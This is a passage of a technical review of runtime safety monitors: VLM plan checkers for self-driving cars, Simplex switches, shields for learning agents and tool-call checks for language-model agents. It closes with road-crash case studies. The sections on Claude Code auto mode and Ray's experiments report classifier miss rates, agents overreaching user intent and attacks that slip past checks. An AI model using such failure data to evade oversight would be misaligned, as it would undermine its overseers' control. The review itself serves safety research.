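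Yu and colleagues compared this lane-aware monitor with two monitors that don't use the text. The time-headway monitor raises an alarm if another road user is in the area the car could reach within two seconds. SelfOracle, like the monitor on the taxiing aircraft, detects anomalies from an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The last column covers 15 additional unsafe paths that the researchers selected from hazardous scenes.

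| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Additional unsafe paths flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time headway | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| SelfOracle, simple autoencoder | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 as judge | 7 | 38 | 10 |

The lane-aware monitor did better than both alternatives, but nine unsafe paths are too few to measure the difference precisely. The two-second rule is also much simpler than RSS, so the comparison does not show that checking explanations beats a full distance rule. Yu and colleagues describe the alternatives as simple reference points.

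Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo produces a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, took about 0.1 seconds per check but produced the most false alarms of the four judges tested. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds, and a small Qwen model took 30.5. Opus, the most accurate judge, was not timed.

Yu and colleagues recommend choosing the alarm threshold according to how disruptive the response is. When only a score of 1 raised an alarm, 77–88% of the lane-aware monitor's alarms were genuine mismatches, but it found only 27–42% of all mismatches. That suits a disruptive fallback manoeuvre. With a threshold of 4, the monitor found nearly all mismatches, but more than half of its alarms were false, which is acceptable only for a response that causes little disruption, such as saving the plan for review.

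The monitor depends on a person having already removed the unreliable explanations, which nobody can do while the car is moving. If Alpamayo misinterprets the scene and plans a path that fits its mistake, the explanation and path agree and the monitor raises no alarm. Eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set of 150 came with unreliable explanations. The study was also offline, so the alarms did not affect the car's driving.

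### A Simplex switch on the direction of travel

In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (April 2026) ran a direction-conflict monitor while a simulated car was driving. They built it as a Simplex decision module around LMDrive, a driving model that takes text instructions. The backup was CARLA's rule-based autopilot, which has access to the simulator's exact data.

The module compares the model's path with the navigation command. If the command is to turn left, the path must point at least 20 degrees left as the car approaches the junction. A second rule is broken if the throttle is applied but the car does not move for about 1.5 seconds. If either rule is broken, the backup takes control for at least a second and keeps it until both rules hold again.

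The monitor did not help in the 96 logged route runs, because neither rule was ever broken and the backup never took over. The runs provide no evidence about whether switching to the backup when directions conflict would make driving safer.

The monitor nevertheless affected the driving, because the software around it always limited steering to 80% of its range and throttle to 90%. Li and colleagues had also improved LMDrive's text input, with instructions such as "turn left, but yield to the pedestrian". A retrained LMDrive given this text had an average driving score of 40.45, and adding the monitor reduced it to 35.74. The score combines route completion with penalties for infractions.

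Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the steering limit. They argue that the better text led the model to take sharper evasive action, which the limit cut short. This is plausible, since the rules never fired. However, they did not test the monitor without the limits, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap slightly. A standard Simplex module avoids this problem by passing accepted commands unchanged.

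A simple distance-based brake, which made an emergency stop whenever the time to collision fell below two seconds, did worse. It reduced the retrained model's score with ordinary text from 32.49 to 22.02. False alarms made the car stop and restart until some routes ended with the car blocked.

### One dangerous plan in 10,000

The test sets contain far more danger than ordinary driving. In Marques and colleagues' data, 16% of plans were unsafe, so about a quarter of the calibrated Qwen monitor's alarms were real. On the road, the share would be much lower. If *p* is the proportion of plans that are dangerous, *r* the proportion of dangerous plans flagged and *f* the proportion of safe plans flagged, the share of alarms that are real is

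*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If one plan in 10,000 is dangerous, a million plans include 100 dangerous ones and 999,900 safe ones. The calibrated Qwen monitor would flag about 90 of the dangerous plans and 518,000 of the safe ones, so about one alarm in 5,800 would be correct. The table applies the same calculation to the other monitors, assuming each study's error rates hold for ordinary plans.

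| Monitor | Dangerous plans flagged (of 100) | Safe plans flagged (of 999,900) | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic observer, 16-bit, video | 77 | 467,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Calibrated Qwen | 90 | 518,000 | 1 in 5,800 |
| Calibrated Cosmos | 88 | 445,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Lane-aware reasoning check, Opus | 78 | 198,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Action-conditioned monitor | 77 | 120,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
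| Raw Cosmos | 39 | 19,000 | 1 in 490 |
| Brusnicki and colleagues' trained model | 91 | 32,000 | 1 in 350 |

Calibration makes Cosmos catch more than twice as many dangerous plans, but also makes each alarm about ten times less likely to be real. The base rate is invented, and the studies counted different things, such as images, clips and plans. False alarms may also be rarer on a quiet motorway than in scenarios researchers chose for their difficulty. Even so, for half of all alarms to be real at 90% recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall enormously, to about one in 11,000 safe plans.

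To show with 95% confidence that a monitor is that good, engineers would need to test it on about 33,000 independent safe plans, even if it raised no false alarms. Marques and colleagues had 12,832 safe frames, and many were not independent because they were close together in the same video.

None of these monitors should therefore be allowed to brake hard on a single alarm. If the calibrated Qwen monitor checked two plans a second, it would raise about one false alarm a second, and the car could hardly drive. Braking only on "unsafe" verdicts would still allow up to 100,000 needless interventions per million plans. Each one would delay the passengers and could cause a rear-end collision.

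Requiring repeated alarms reduces false alarms but also misses more real problems. When Yu and colleagues required two consecutive flags from the lane-aware monitor with the small Qwen judge, false alarms fell from 16 to 2 among 67 matching pairs, while detected mismatches fell from 22 to 15 out of 25. In the *AutoAgent0* encounter, a similar requirement suppressed the warning that should have stopped the car.

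An emergency brake needs a much lower false-alarm rate but can miss more hazards if another system handles most of them first. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake for objects that suddenly enter the car's path. In simulation, it braked in 1.12% of the trials that needed no braking and missed 24.2% of avoidable collisions. These rates are per encounter, so they are not directly comparable with rates per plan.

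A VLM can also influence the car's speed without commanding the brakes. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one to set the limits of an RSS-based rule envelope. Every two seconds, the model labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting from fixed lists. A hand-written mapping converts these labels into estimates of tyre grip and visibility, and a conventional controller drives within the resulting limits, updating its commands 20 times a second. The car slows down before it reaches a snowy bend. It completed every trial in CARLA.

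This arrangement addresses the problem Koopman and colleagues raised of choosing the right braking assumptions for the road ahead. A false report of snow makes the car drive too slowly, which is usually less harmful than an emergency stop. Labeling a snowy road as dry is still dangerous, because the controller will then follow limits that are too loose. The model's only surface labels are dry, wet and snow, so it cannot report black ice.

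## Shields: blocking unsafe actions by learned agents

A Simplex design switches control of the whole machine to a backup controller when the advanced controller proposes something dangerous. A shield blocks or replaces only the unsafe action, and the agent makes the next decision as usual. A program usually calculates the shield from a written rule, so engineers don't have to work out by hand which actions are safe in each situation.

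*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for hardware designs too complex to verify. Its example is a traffic light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never have green at once, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for an interval before green switches from one road to the other. A table of forbidden outputs is enough to enforce the first two rules. The third also requires memory, because whether the highway may have green depends on which road had it last.

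The shield must enforce these rules whatever the controller does, and it must change the controller's output only when necessary and as little as possible. Bloem and colleagues call these requirements correctness and minimum interference. Without the second requirement, a shield could keep every light red, which would be correct but would stop all traffic.

### A game against the environment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. The method needs a rule written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time such as "always" and "next". It also needs an abstraction, which is a simplified model of everything the environment might do. An algorithm combines the two into a game in which the environment chooses what happens, the agent chooses an action, and the agent wins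 if it never breaks the rule. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent in the winning region, the set of states from which it can win whatever the environment does.

Suppose a robot and a forklift share a warehouse laid out as a three-by-three grid of squares. A shelf fills the centre square, so the other eight form a loop. A charging bay opens off one of these eight, called the entrance square. In each turn the robot moves one square or waits, and then the forklift does the same. The rule is that they must never collide. The robot can always get away on the loop because it is as fast as the forklift, but the forklift can trap it in the bay.

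The algorithm starts with every arrangement in which the two vehicles are on different squares and removes those from which the robot cannot be sure of avoiding a collision. With the robot in the bay and about to move, there are three cases:

- If the forklift is on the entrance square, the robot has no way out, and the forklift can drive in. The algorithm removes this arrangement.
- If the forklift is one square from the entrance, the robot can leave, but the forklift can then hit it. If the robot waits, the forklift can take the entrance square, which leads to the arrangement already removed. The algorithm removes this one too.
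- If the forklift is two or more squares from the entrance, the robot can leave and drive off the other way round the loop. These arrangements stay.

No other arrangements are removed, so those that remain form the winning region. Since the forklift moves after the robot, the shield lets the robot enter the bay only when the forklift is at least three squares from the entrance. Entering when the forklift is two squares away would cause no collision in that turn, but the forklift could then trap the robot in the bay.

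Rules about timing work the same way. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank and must leave the valve open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Up to two litres can flow in per second, so opening the valve may add six litres before the agent can close it again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game for this tank has 602 states.

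The game assumes the worst of the environment, but a real forklift driver isn't trying to hit the robot, so the robot will sometimes wait outside the bay unnecessarily. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that replace this worst-case assumption with probabilities and an adjustable threshold, for simulated grids such as a slippery path beside lava. Its software generates the model of the grid automatically and calculates the shield once, before training starts.

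### Offering safe actions or correcting a chosen one

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, and the agent picks one. A post-posed shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. It also works with a finished agent that can't be retrained, and the agent requires no information about the shield. The replacement may be a poor choice, because the shield only requires it to be safe. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent rank its preferred actions, so that the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one.

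When a shield replaces a learning agent's unsafe action, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from the correction. The training algorithm can punish the unsafe choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. An agent rewarded this way has no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions, much like the pendulum networks that Phan and colleagues trained on corrected commands. Punishment doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop either, so the shield has to stay in place after training in both cases.

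Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action, regardless of the learning algorithm or how far training has progressed. They also prove minimum interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation.

The shield is correct only if the abstraction includes everything the real environment can do. If the forklift can cover two squares in a turn, the robot may enter the bay with the forklift three squares away and get trapped. In the game, the agent wins if any event outside the abstraction occurs, so the proof does not cover what happens afterwards.

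### When perception supplies the state

Like the drone's braking rule, a shield relies on perception for the current state. If a neural network estimates that the forklift is three squares away when it is only two, the shield lets the robot into the bay.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) has the network output a set of possible states. Conformal prediction makes the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. However, the calibration images come from runs without a shield, in which the agent acts at random. A shielded agent visits different states, so the chosen probability may not hold for it. The paper leaves a proof of safety to future work.

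*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) addresses this problem by measuring how often the network gives each answer in each true state. These rates stay the same when the agent visits some states more often than before. Because the data are limited, each rate is a range instead of a single number. The shield uses these ranges and the history of actions and observations to calculate how likely each state is. It permits an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under every combination of rates within the ranges.

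Their worked example has two states, which could stand for a distant forklift that isn't moving and a near one. Before the new image, the probability that it is distant lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then answers "distant". It gives that answer 70–90% of the time when the forklift is distant and 20–40% of the time when it is near. In the worst case, the updated probability is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

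and in the best case it is 0.87. A shield that requires a probability of 0.6 blocks the robot from entering the bay. A shield that used only the middle of each range would calculate 0.73 and let it in.

The guarantee weakens quickly over time. If each permitted action is safe with probability at least *β*, and a safe action keeps the agent in the safe set with probability at least *γ*, the agent stays safe for *H* steps with probability at least (*βγ*)^*H*. Scarbro and Mangal tested values of *β* up to 0.95 on models in which *γ* was 1. Over the 20 steps of their aircraft-taxiing test, the strictest threshold guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe.

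They measured actual performance in 200 simulated runs for each shield and setting. A run failed if the agent reached an unsafe state, and it got stuck if the shield blocked every action. The table shows each shield at the threshold with the fewest failures, for the taxiing aircraft and an agent crossing a grid of obstacles.

| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Grid: failed | Grid: stuck |
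|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| History, single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| History, worst case over ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

The worst-case shield was safer than the one with single estimates in both tests. But it completed 14% of runs on the grid, where 50 states produce only three different observations. In a pole-balancing test, each observation almost identified the state, and every shield that was practical to run completed 97–99% of runs. The worst-case calculation was too slow to use on the two largest models, including the pole.

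When the state is known, an agent in the winning region always has at least one safe action. That guarantee fails when the state is uncertain, because an action that is safe in one possible state can be fatal in another. If the forklift might be on either side of the robot, the shield may have to block driving left, driving right and waiting. A shield that relies on perception therefore needs a fallback for when no action is permitted. Scarbro and Mangal's simulations end the run at that point.

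### Which policies a check on tool calls can enforce

Language-model agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software to do things like send an email, move money or delete a file. A shield can check each call before the software carries it out. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which policies such a check can enforce, using the example of an assistant with three rules. It must never email personal information to a recipient who isn't on an approved list, exceed a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient, or send anything after the user revokes its access. Ordinary code can check the transfer limit and the revocation. Deciding whether an email contains personal information requires interpreting its meaning, so that check has to rely on a model that can make mistakes.

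An ideal check never lets the agent break the policy and never interferes with an agent that complies. Ray proves that a check can do both only for safety properties, which are policies where every violation becomes certain at a specific action. The check must also be able to tell from the history whether a violation has become certain.

The rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because however long the agent has gone without confirming, it might still do so. A runtime check has to allow the payment, since blocking it would interfere with an agent that was about to confirm, but the payment cannot be reversed if the confirmation never comes. The general proof uses the same reasoning. Suppose a policy forbids an endless sequence of actions, but every initial part of that sequence could still continue in a way the policy permits. The check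 has to allow each action in turn, so it allows the whole forbidden sequence. A company could avoid the problem by requiring confirmation before payment.

This guarantee is relative to judgements that Ray's theorem treats as fixed, such as whether an email contains personal information. If a language model makes these judgements, the check strictly enforces the policy according to the model's answers, even when they are wrong.

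The language used to write the rules also affects whether a program can determine if a set of rules would ever block anything. No program can do this for every set of rules if the language allows two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. It is possible in a more limited language where counters only increase, which can still express spending limits, quotas and revoked access.

### MENTOR: rules from a written manual

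Companies usually write their procedures in ordinary language. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) converts a manual of such procedures into a shield. In the paper's example, an agent books business trips under three rules: check the distance before any booking, take no flights under 500 kilometres, and book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

Claude Opus 5 writes the formal rules in advance, working in several roles. A translator turns the manual into temporal-logic rules about the order of calls and constraints on their contents. An evaluator writes test cases from the manual and labels them as compliant or not. A conventional program compares the labels with the results of applying the formal rules, and the models revise whichever is wrong. Agreement is evidence that the translation is right, but it doesn't prove that the rules capture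 the whole manual. The shield uses the finished rules for every task, and the agent cannot change them.

An algorithm then turns the temporal rules into a game between the agent and its surroundings, as for the warehouse robot. It marks calls that would make compliance impossible and calls that bring the task closer to completion. If the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago before checking the distance, the shield blocks the call and prompts it to check. The distance is 700 kilometres, so a flight is allowed. If the agent then tries to book business class without an urgent reason, the shield blocks that call and suggests economy.

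The manual also requires the agent to make the booking eventually, which a pure blocking rule cannot enforce. MENTOR rejects the agent's request to finish until it has made the booking. This turns the requirement into a safety property, because finishing before booking is a definite violation. The agent might still never book anything, so MENTOR stops rejecting the request after a set number of calls.

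A second language model, the labeler, puts the facts into a fixed form, and every verdict after that is deterministic. The labeler extracts the cities and any urgent reason from the user's request and sorts written results into categories such as "500 km or more". If it extracts an urgent reason that the user never gave, the shield permits business class.

Anand and colleagues counted a task as passed only if the agent completed it and complied with the manual in all five attempts. On 47 tasks from one business manual, the Gemma 4 model passed 51% without a guard, 72% with MENTOR, 62% with AgentSpec and 28% with DynaGuard. DynaGuard has a language model judge every call. AgentSpec enforces fixed rules, which the researchers produced with MENTOR's translation process, but it doesn't suggest what to do next. The standard errors are about 7 percentage points, so the gap between MENTOR and AgentSpec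 could be partly chance. However, the researchers also saw agents under the other guards keep repeating blocked calls.

Stronger models also benefited. GPT-5.4 mini's pass rate on airline tasks rose from 34% to 61%. In the other 39% of tasks, the agent failed at least once in five attempts. Those failures could have come from the translation, the labeler or an agent that ignored the advice. Weaker models wrote worse rules when they did the translation. Small commercial models were good enough as labelers, but small open models needed extra training first.

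### VEPA: rules that change during use

A manual may not cover every risk that appears later. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model revise the rules while the agent is in service, but gives it no direct control over decisions. Each rule combines a condition with a verdict, such as refusing to send confidential data to a recipient outside the organisation. A small model converts each event into a record with fixed fields, such as actor, action, data and recipient. Conventional code then applies the rules.

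After each batch of events, the system receives feedback on which decisions were right. A larger model then proposes a patch that adds, deletes, rewrites, splits or merges rules. The verifier, a conventional program, rejects the patch if a rule is malformed or if two rules with opposite verdicts could apply to the same event. Among the versions that pass, the system selects one that balances fixing new errors against preserving correct decisions.

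A rule that passes the verifier has no effect until enough evidence supports it. VEPA counts the past events on which the rule would have been right and wrong, and uses these counts to calculate a cautious upper estimate of its error rate. If the system initially treats all error rates as equally likely and requires 95% confidence that the rule errs at most 10% of the time, the rule needs 28 supporting cases and none against. With one case against, it needs 44 supporting cases. If later feedback raises the estimate above the limit, the rule becomes inactive again.

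Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on three collections of safe and unsafe agent behaviour. By the end, active rules covered 80% to 89% of new events. On those events, VEPA had F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.76 in two of the collections, compared with 0.79 and 0.67 for the best guard that used a language model. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect guard would score 1. In a test that mixed all three collections, removing the verifier lowered F1 by 0.13 and removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.03.

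These scores also show the limits of determinism. VEPA always reaches the same verdict for a given record, and no two active rules contradict each other, but the verdict can be wrong every time. Converting an event into a record can also fail before any rule applies. When no active rule covers an event, VEPA gives no verdict, and Nguyen and colleagues let a language model decide. The model cannot overrule an active rule.

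### Certifying a fallible judge

Recorded examples can bound only the average error rate of a model that judges meaning. Ray therefore offers a second kind of certificate, which bounds the probability of missing any violation during a whole task. If a task has up to *H* actions and the designer accepts a total risk of *δ*, conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the judge misses each violation with probability at most *δ*/*H*.

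For a task of *H* = 20 actions and a total risk of 5%, the judge may miss at most 5% / 20 = 0.25% of violations. Certifying that rate takes at least 399 recorded violations. Calibrating on complete recorded tasks removes the division by *H*, but it requires the recorded tasks as a whole to resemble future ones.

In Ray's experiments, judges often met the bound only by blocking everything. Twenty-three models judged 97 legitimate instructions and 35 harmful ones. With a 5% target, all 23 blocked everything. Half of the examples were used for calibration, and that half included only 17 or 18 harmful instructions, fewer than the 19 that a 5% bound needs. With a 10% target, the Gemma 2 model missed 1% of harmful instructions but blocked 78% of legitimate ones.

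More data would help calibrate the judge, but it cannot improve the information the judge receives for each decision. That information sets the lowest possible false-alarm rate at each miss rate, and no combination of judges using the same information can do better. A judge that is also told who requested a payment can do better than one that receives only the amount.

Blocking also changes what the agent does next, and recordings made without the check cannot show this. After a blocked call, an agent might stop or might try something else that is harmful. Ray ran a small agent 949 times with each of several checks while attackers tried to misdirect it. Without a check, 45 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 25% of its tasks. The strictest check blocked 78% of calls, which cut successful attacks to 4 and completed tasks to 18%. Ray also compared 389 tasks one by one and found that this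 check had prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was running.

### Error rates of a deployed permission system

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measured error rates for a system that combines fixed rules with a learned judge. Claude Code is a programming agent that can run commands on a user's computer. It used to ask permission for most commands, and users approved 93% of the requests. In auto mode, software makes most of these decisions.

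Claude Code's auto mode applies fixed rules before its learned judge, and most of these rules permit actions instead of blocking them. The agent may read and search files and edit those inside the project folder without further checks, since users can review and undo such edits. Users can also add their own rules, but a rule that permits too much is dangerous because it bypasses the judge. Auto mode therefore suspends any rule that it recognises as allowing arbitrary code, such as permission to run every Python script. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), almost half of active command-line users had created a rule for shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow arbitrary code.

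Everything else goes to a classifier based on a language model. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so it judges the agent by its actions. Anthropic tested both stages on ordinary use by its employees, on real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

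| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The system blocks an action only when both stages agree, so the second stage adds misses, but it cuts needless blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

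In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. A written rule can detect the command that overwrites history, but determining whether the user wanted it requires interpreting the request.

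The session continues after a blocked action. The agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control passes to the user. If no user is present, the program stops.

Whether these error rates are acceptable depends partly on how well people do the same job. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of sessions, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less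 careful. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Auto mode also has "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. The prohibition is fixed, but a learned model still has to identify the actions it covers, so enforcement is less certain than for a transfer limit, which ordinary code can check by adding up the amounts.

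## Three road incidents that the safety logic did not foresee

Software can follow its safety rules exactly and still cause harm in a situation nobody planned for. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car detected an emergency, but its rules suppressed braking. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi responded to a collision by pulling over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. In the same city in 2025, Waymo robotaxis sent so many confirmation requests at once that remote staff could not keep up. The companies have published only parts of their designs, and none of the systems clearly matches a Simplex architecture. Still, the public accounts are detailed enough to locate each failure.

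### Uber, 2018: suppressed authority

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline based on the car's data.

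The system combined lidar, radar and camera data to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path using design rules, under which a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane and an "other" object would stay where it was. The prediction also used the object's earlier positions, but the system discarded them and treated the object as new whenever its classification changed.

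| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
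| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans to slow gradually |

The sensors first detected the woman from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the system tracked her until the crash. Her successive positions would have shown her moving sideways towards the car's lane, but the system kept deleting them. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The unstable classification was therefore dangerous mainly because of the rules that depended on it. A geometric check like the one in Perception Simplex would not have depended on the classification, but its guarantee doesn't cover obstacles that move into the car's path.

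Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber introduced this delay because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. The delay resembles the requirement for repeated alarms, which suppressed the warning in the *AutoAgent0* encounter. If the danger remained after that second, the car braked only if it could still avoid the collision within the two limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

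The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered as much as the delay. At 5 metres per second cubed, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, but the car had only 1.2 seconds left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking at once within those limits, it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 miles per hour, instead of the actual 39 (63 kilometres per hour). With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been 20 to 25 miles per hour. Police tests found that the car could brake at an average of about 9 metres per second squared on that road. At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, roughly the distance that remained.

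The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but this was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller could not prioritise if both systems issued braking commands. The car therefore lacked a decision module to choose between its two braking systems.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own system switched on. Braking started 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. In 17 versions, this gave her time to get clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo specified pedestrian braking only for speeds up to 43 miles per hour, which was about the car's speed then. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed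 course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's system would have acted only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system detected the emergency, so the important difference was that Volvo's system was allowed to brake hard.

Uber's design relied on the employee to do this instead, but it gave her no alert when the suppression began. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, according to phone records. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. About five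 months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB's report cites research that people monitor automation badly and become less watchful as it fails less often.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software no longer suppressed emergency braking, and it braked even if that could only make a crash less severe. It kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because Uber had changed its radar frequencies and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber reported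 no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, so this doesn't establish how often the software would have braked needlessly at 45.

### Cruise, 2023: a harmful fallback

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossed against the signal in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan in the next lane. Both cars had just set off from a traffic light. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. It then drove another 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

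Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of Exponent's analysis, so the public can see only part of the system's architecture. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines that analysis with a law firm's report into a single timeline.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | Robotaxi predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane and keeps accelerating |
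| −4.8 | Predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan indicate a possible collision |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | Robotaxi loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| −0.25 | Robotaxi sends braking and steering commands at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | Robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | Robotaxi starts to pull over |
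| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a second stop |
| 8.8 | Robotaxi comes to rest |

A learned model had predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the robotaxi's lane in time, so the robotaxi accelerated towards her while she was still in the lane. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan, but it only checked whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might collide with each other.

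Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian only if it had started braking by the moment she landed in its lane. It started about half a second later, after covering more than four of the 6.6 metres between them. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman puts more weight on the earlier warning signs. She had stopped in live traffic and another car had struck her a few feet away, yet the robotaxi did not slow down.

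A careful driver would not have moved off again after the impact. According to Cruise's recall notice, published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the robotaxi was designed either to pull over or to stay where it was after a collision, depending on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Pulling over can prevent a second crash after a minor scrape along the side.

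The collision detection system classified this frontal impact as a side impact, which called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car's body hid much of the area around the pedestrian from the lidar, and the system's tracked position for her did not match her real one. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, which would have satisfied the rule, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it set off to find a place to stop. It would probably have stayed still if it had correctly classified the impact or identified its lane.

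The unstable classification of the pedestrian did not contribute to this second movement. Exponent explains that the post-collision rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The rules therefore allowed the car to pull over even after a presumed collision with a person, as long as the impact seemed to be on the side.

The robotaxi's software was in control throughout. Cruise's remote contractors in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. It stopped only because the pedestrian's body made one rear wheel turn at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Koopman notes that the robotaxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A simple check on wheel speeds limited the harm, although nobody had designed it to detect a trapped person.

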